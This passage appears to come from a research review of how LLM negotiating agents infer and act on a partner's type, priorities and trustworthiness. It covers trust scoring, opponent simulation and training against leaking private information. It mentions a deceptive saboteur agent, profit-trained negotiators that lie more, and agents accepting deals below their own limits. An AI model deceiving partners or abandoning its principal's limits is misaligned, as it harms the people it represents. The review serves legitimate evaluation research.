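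When GPT-5.4 was told what its opponent actually believed it would do, it chose the best available option in 96.3% of 54 decisions, up from 66.7%. Asking GPT-5.4 to write down its own estimate of that belief did not reliably improve its predictions.

Training can make a model dependent on a description of its partner. Xie and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, to predict opponents' moves from examples that stated the opponent's type and settings. Its typical error was about 11 percentage points with that information and about 23 without it, roughly what a constant guess of 50% had scored on an earlier set of games. The researchers then continued training two versions, one that always saw the description and one that saw it half the time. On new games without descriptions, the typical error was about 22 points for the first version and 18 for the second. The improvement was uneven,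 and predictions got worse for the simplest of the three belief-forming opponents.

This is a milder form of what happened to the labelled agents in the Google study. A developer who trains a bargaining agent on conversations labelled "hardball" or "fair" may get an agent that responds well when partners are labelled but badly when they are not.

Success against familiar opponents did not always carry over to unfamiliar ones either. In separate experiments, Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on examples of good moves. As the seeker, it raised its average score over a 50-round match against one of its training opponents from −13.5 to 2.3. Against GPT-5.4, which was not a training opponent, it scored 1.9 as the seeker but −14.7 as the hider.

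A model's internal activity may also contain better information about its partner than its answers do. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) studied Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss in games with hidden information. In one game, the model played repeatedly against an opponent with a fixed but unknown strategy. The researchers trained a probe, a simple statistical tool, to estimate that strategy from the model's internal activity. The probe's estimates were more accurate than the answers the models gave when asked.

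The models still did not act on this information well. Sobotka and colleagues calculated that the best move given the probe's estimates would have raised the payoff in about 95% of games. Putting the estimates into the prompt influenced the models' choices more strongly, but did not consistently raise their payoffs. The models also gave too much weight to the first and latest moves, and their estimates became less consistent as games went on. A partner who begins with a few generous offers and then turns greedy could benefit from both habits.

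### Knowing what the partner wants

In bargaining, a guess about the partner's priorities is useful only if the agent acts on it. Cosentino and colleagues found that their agents modelled their partners well but did not reliably get better deals. The agents, which ran on the large open model Qwen3-235B, negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including the price, delivery date, colour and warranty. In some talks, one or both agents received a summary of which terms mattered most to the other side.

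The table shows the results, with 100 talks in each row. A score of 0 is the worst deal an agent would accept and 1 is its ideal deal.

| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | Talks without a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller knew the other side's priorities, the buyer's score rose by 0.069. The seller's score fell by 0.044, which is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that the seller benefited from knowing more.

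Sellers tended to move their offers towards what they believed the buyer wanted, while buyers moved theirs away from what they believed the seller wanted. When the two sides preferred different models, interiors, warranties or service packages, buyers got their choice in 63–91% of cases. Sellers who gave way on the model or interior did not get a better price in return. Their average price differed by less than $1,000 from the average in deals where the buyer gave way.

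A bicycle seller who behaved like this would discover that the buyer badly wants a lock, add one for free and still lower the price to $230. A better negotiator would include the lock only if the buyer paid $250. Reading a partner accurately can therefore make a conciliatory agent easier to exploit, because it can tell more precisely which concessions the partner wants.

The same weakness appears in price bargaining. In TERMS-Bench, Zhang and colleagues have every agent state its estimate of the partner's hidden type with each offer. Even having exact probabilities for that type hardly improved Claude Opus 4.7's results.

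### Knowing whom to trust

An agent that can identify an unfair partner should find it easier to compromise with fair ones. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) tested this with groups of five agents that negotiated 20 different projects in a row. An agreement needed four of the five votes. One agent secretly wanted every negotiation to fail, but had to give plausible reasons for its votes. Every project had at least one deal that the other four could all accept, so they never needed the saboteur's vote.

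After each negotiation, every agent gave each of the others a trust score between 0 and 1, and it could carry only these scores into the next negotiation. The researchers compared three ways of producing the scores: a formula that adds up the good and bad conduct the model reported, a fixed rubric, and criteria the model chose for itself.

Most of the results concern Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. In groups with two agents that bargained hard and two that were keen to agree, agents gave the saboteur the lowest score in 82.5–100% of assessments by the fifth negotiation. But having the scores did not significantly raise the agreement rate in any condition.

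Sarker and colleagues then added instructions on how to interpret the scores and use them when proposing and voting. The next table gives Grok's agreement rates in groups with one hard bargainer and three agreeable agents. In the third column, agents with these instructions received scores that had been formed without them. In the last column, agents had the instructions from the start.

| How agents scored trust | Scores only | Same scores plus instructions | Instructions from the start |
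|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 35.5% | 66.0% | 68.5% |
| Fixed rubric | 37.0% | 65.0% | 58.0% |
| Model's own criteria | 45.0% | 61.5% | 68.5% |

Without any trust scores, Grok's groups agreed in 45.5% of negotiations. The third column shows that the agents already had useful information but were not using it. The instructions alone cannot explain the gain, since groups with instructions but identical scores for everyone agreed in 49.0% of negotiations, and groups with random scores in 55.5%. Neither rate was significantly better than the rate without scores.

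In some of the failures, agents rejected a good proposal even though they trusted the agent who made it. In others, an honest agent expected the saboteur to reject a proposal, concluded that it would fail, and rejected it too, although the four votes besides the saboteur's were enough to pass it.

With two hard bargainers in the group, applying the instructions to Grok's existing scores raised agreement by only 3.5 to 8 points, which could be chance. The instructions made no significant difference for Gemini, although it was better than Grok at identifying the saboteur when it chose its own criteria. Agents using their own criteria recognised a saboteur run by Gemini in at least 96.6% of assessments and one run by Grok in 89.2–96.0%.

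In the same study, GPT-5.4 Mini without reasoning reached agreement in 99.5% of negotiations, but in about two thirds of all negotiations at least one agent accepted a deal below its own minimum. The models in TERMS-Bench almost never did this when negotiating a single price, so models may be less likely to keep to their own limits when several parties and issues are involved.

### Simulating the partner before each move

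One remedy is to have the agent test its options on a model of the partner before it acts. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed this for repeated negotiations between the same partners, without changing the base model's parameters.

A second language model reads the record of earlier negotiations, summarises how the partner behaves and imitates the partner. The agent drafts several strategies, usually five, and writes the next message for each. For each message, it plays out the rest of the negotiation against the imitation partner, then sends the message with the highest simulated payoff.

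The researchers give two reasons why an agent should adapt instead of relying on one good strategy. First, they prove that no strategy in their games is best against every partner, although "every partner" includes very odd ones, such as one that gives in only to one particular message. The second reason is more practical. They tested seven prompts, including a cunning, a desperate and a fair-minded negotiator, and none did best against all the others. Models did not adapt well by themselves. When two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash negotiated 20 times with the full record in view, their results mostly stayed about the same.

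Simulation improved results against ordinary agents and against agents that used three other methods of learning from experience. It still helped when the partner's limit changed from one negotiation to the next, so the agent must have learned more than a single fixed limit. The size of the benefit depended on the model. On the study's payoff scale, a buyer played by Qwen3 gained 10.0 from simulation and lost 0.4 from reasoning for longer. One played by Claude Sonnet 4 gained 3.0 from simulation and 2.0 from longer reasoning, and the difference between those two gains was well within the margin of error.

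The quality of the imitation partner limits what the agent can gain. The agent's loss is provably at most the sum of the imitation's errors over the partner's turns. If the imitation is off by up to 5% on each of five turns, the agent could lose up to a quarter of the possible payoff. The method also needs a history with the partner, so it offers little help in a first meeting.

Caution is also needed because the agent looks for the message that earns it the most, so it will take what it can from a partner that gives way to anything in its simulation. The agent also remains open to extortion. The classical learning method behind the design guarantees that an agent will eventually do about as well as the best fixed strategy would have done against the moves its partner actually made. Against an extorter, the strategy that looks best by that standard may not be the one that would have made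 the extorter change its terms. The researchers tested partners that adapt, but not one trained specifically to exploit the simulator.

Simulation can also help both sides. In a game where two agents exchanged resources they valued differently, their combined gain was highest when both used simulation.

### Protecting private information from a new partner

Training can also prepare an agent for partners who probe for private information. In *Loyal Agents*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained agents acting on someone's behalf to complete tasks without revealing information the other side could use, such as a buyer's budget. They also trained the agents to ignore invented endorsements and false urgency when making decisions.

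For the first skill, the training includes a second language model, Qwen3.5-35B, which stays fixed and cannot see the private information. It reads the agent's reply, tries to infer that information and writes the other side's response. A judge then scores how useful the reply was for the task and how much private information the second model recovered. The agent's reward is the usefulness minus half the leakage, so refusing to say anything gets a low reward.

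| Model | Leakage before | Leakage after | Usefulness before | Usefulness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 57.7% | 19.0% | 52.5% | 59.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37.0% | 5.6% | 58.1% | 62.8% |
| Marin-8B | 56.6% | 13.0% | 51.5% | 62.5% |

Without this training, GPT-5.5 leaked 19.3% and Claude Opus 4.8 leaked 11.3% on the same test. Qwen3-4B leaked 22.6 points more when its training left out the second model's guesses and the judge instead compared replies directly with a list of secrets. Most of the trained agents' remaining leaks happened when they volunteered an unnecessary fact to support a legitimate request.

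Huang and colleagues then replaced the training opponent with Claude Haiku 4.5, which the agents had not faced before. Qwen3-4B kept 86.5% of its reduction in leakage and Llama-3.1-8B kept 82.5%. For Qwen3-4B, that would be a drop of about 33 points instead of 39. This is good evidence that the skill does not depend on one opponent's way of asking questions. Bergemann and colleagues warn that training against a single opponent may teach an agent only that opponent's habits, and recommend testing for this with a population of opponents. In this case, training against one opponent was enough, perhaps because the same information is worth hiding from any opponent.

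These agents became more discreet without lying more, unlike the negotiators trained purely for profit. At most 3.1% of the 500 replies sampled from each model contained a false or misleading statement, and the rate was similar before and after training.

However, Loyal Agents does not measure price concessions. A seller who never reveals that she would take $200 can still come down to $220 when the buyer refuses to move. Most of the evidence also concerns single replies, and neither opponent had trained against the finished agent. The agent follows the same policy with everyone, so it does not need to identify its partner's type.

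### A test of adjusting to the partner

To show that an agent adjusts to its partner's type, a tester needs to see it concede to a fair partner and hold firm against an unfair one, with neither partner in its training. Suppose two buyers both offer $210 for the bicycle and repeat the offer once. After that, one buyer matches each of the seller's concessions and the other never goes above $220. An agent that can tell them apart should treat them the same at first, then keep conceding to the buyer who matches its concessions and stop conceding to the other. The tester should measure the difference between its concessions to the two buyers, because that difference is zero both for an agent that yields to everyone and for one that yields to nobody.

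The two buyers should use the same friendly tone, so that the agent has to judge them by their offers. The tester can also swap the buyers' records, a check similar to the random trust scores that Sarker and colleagues used. If the agent's behaviour does not change with the record, the agent is not using it.

The test should include a third buyer who accepts whatever the seller proposes. An agent that only works out what its partner will tolerate would pass with the first two buyers but charge this one $300. An agent that adjusts to fairness would charge him about the same as the buyer who matched its concessions.

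The tester should then train a fourth buyer against the finished agent. In the Google study, a new partner learned to extort the same agent that had adapted well to fixed strategies. A buyer trained this way might make a few fair concessions until the agent treated it as cooperative, then stop conceding. An agent that keeps updating its guess about the buyer's type would lose something before it detected the change, and the tester could measure how much.

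None of these studies ran all four parts. Weis and colleagues came closest, with agents that inferred the partner's type, acted on it and faced a trained exploiter. But the random rules those agents learned from covered every fixed strategy that remembers one round, so few partners of that kind would be unfamiliar to them in a test.
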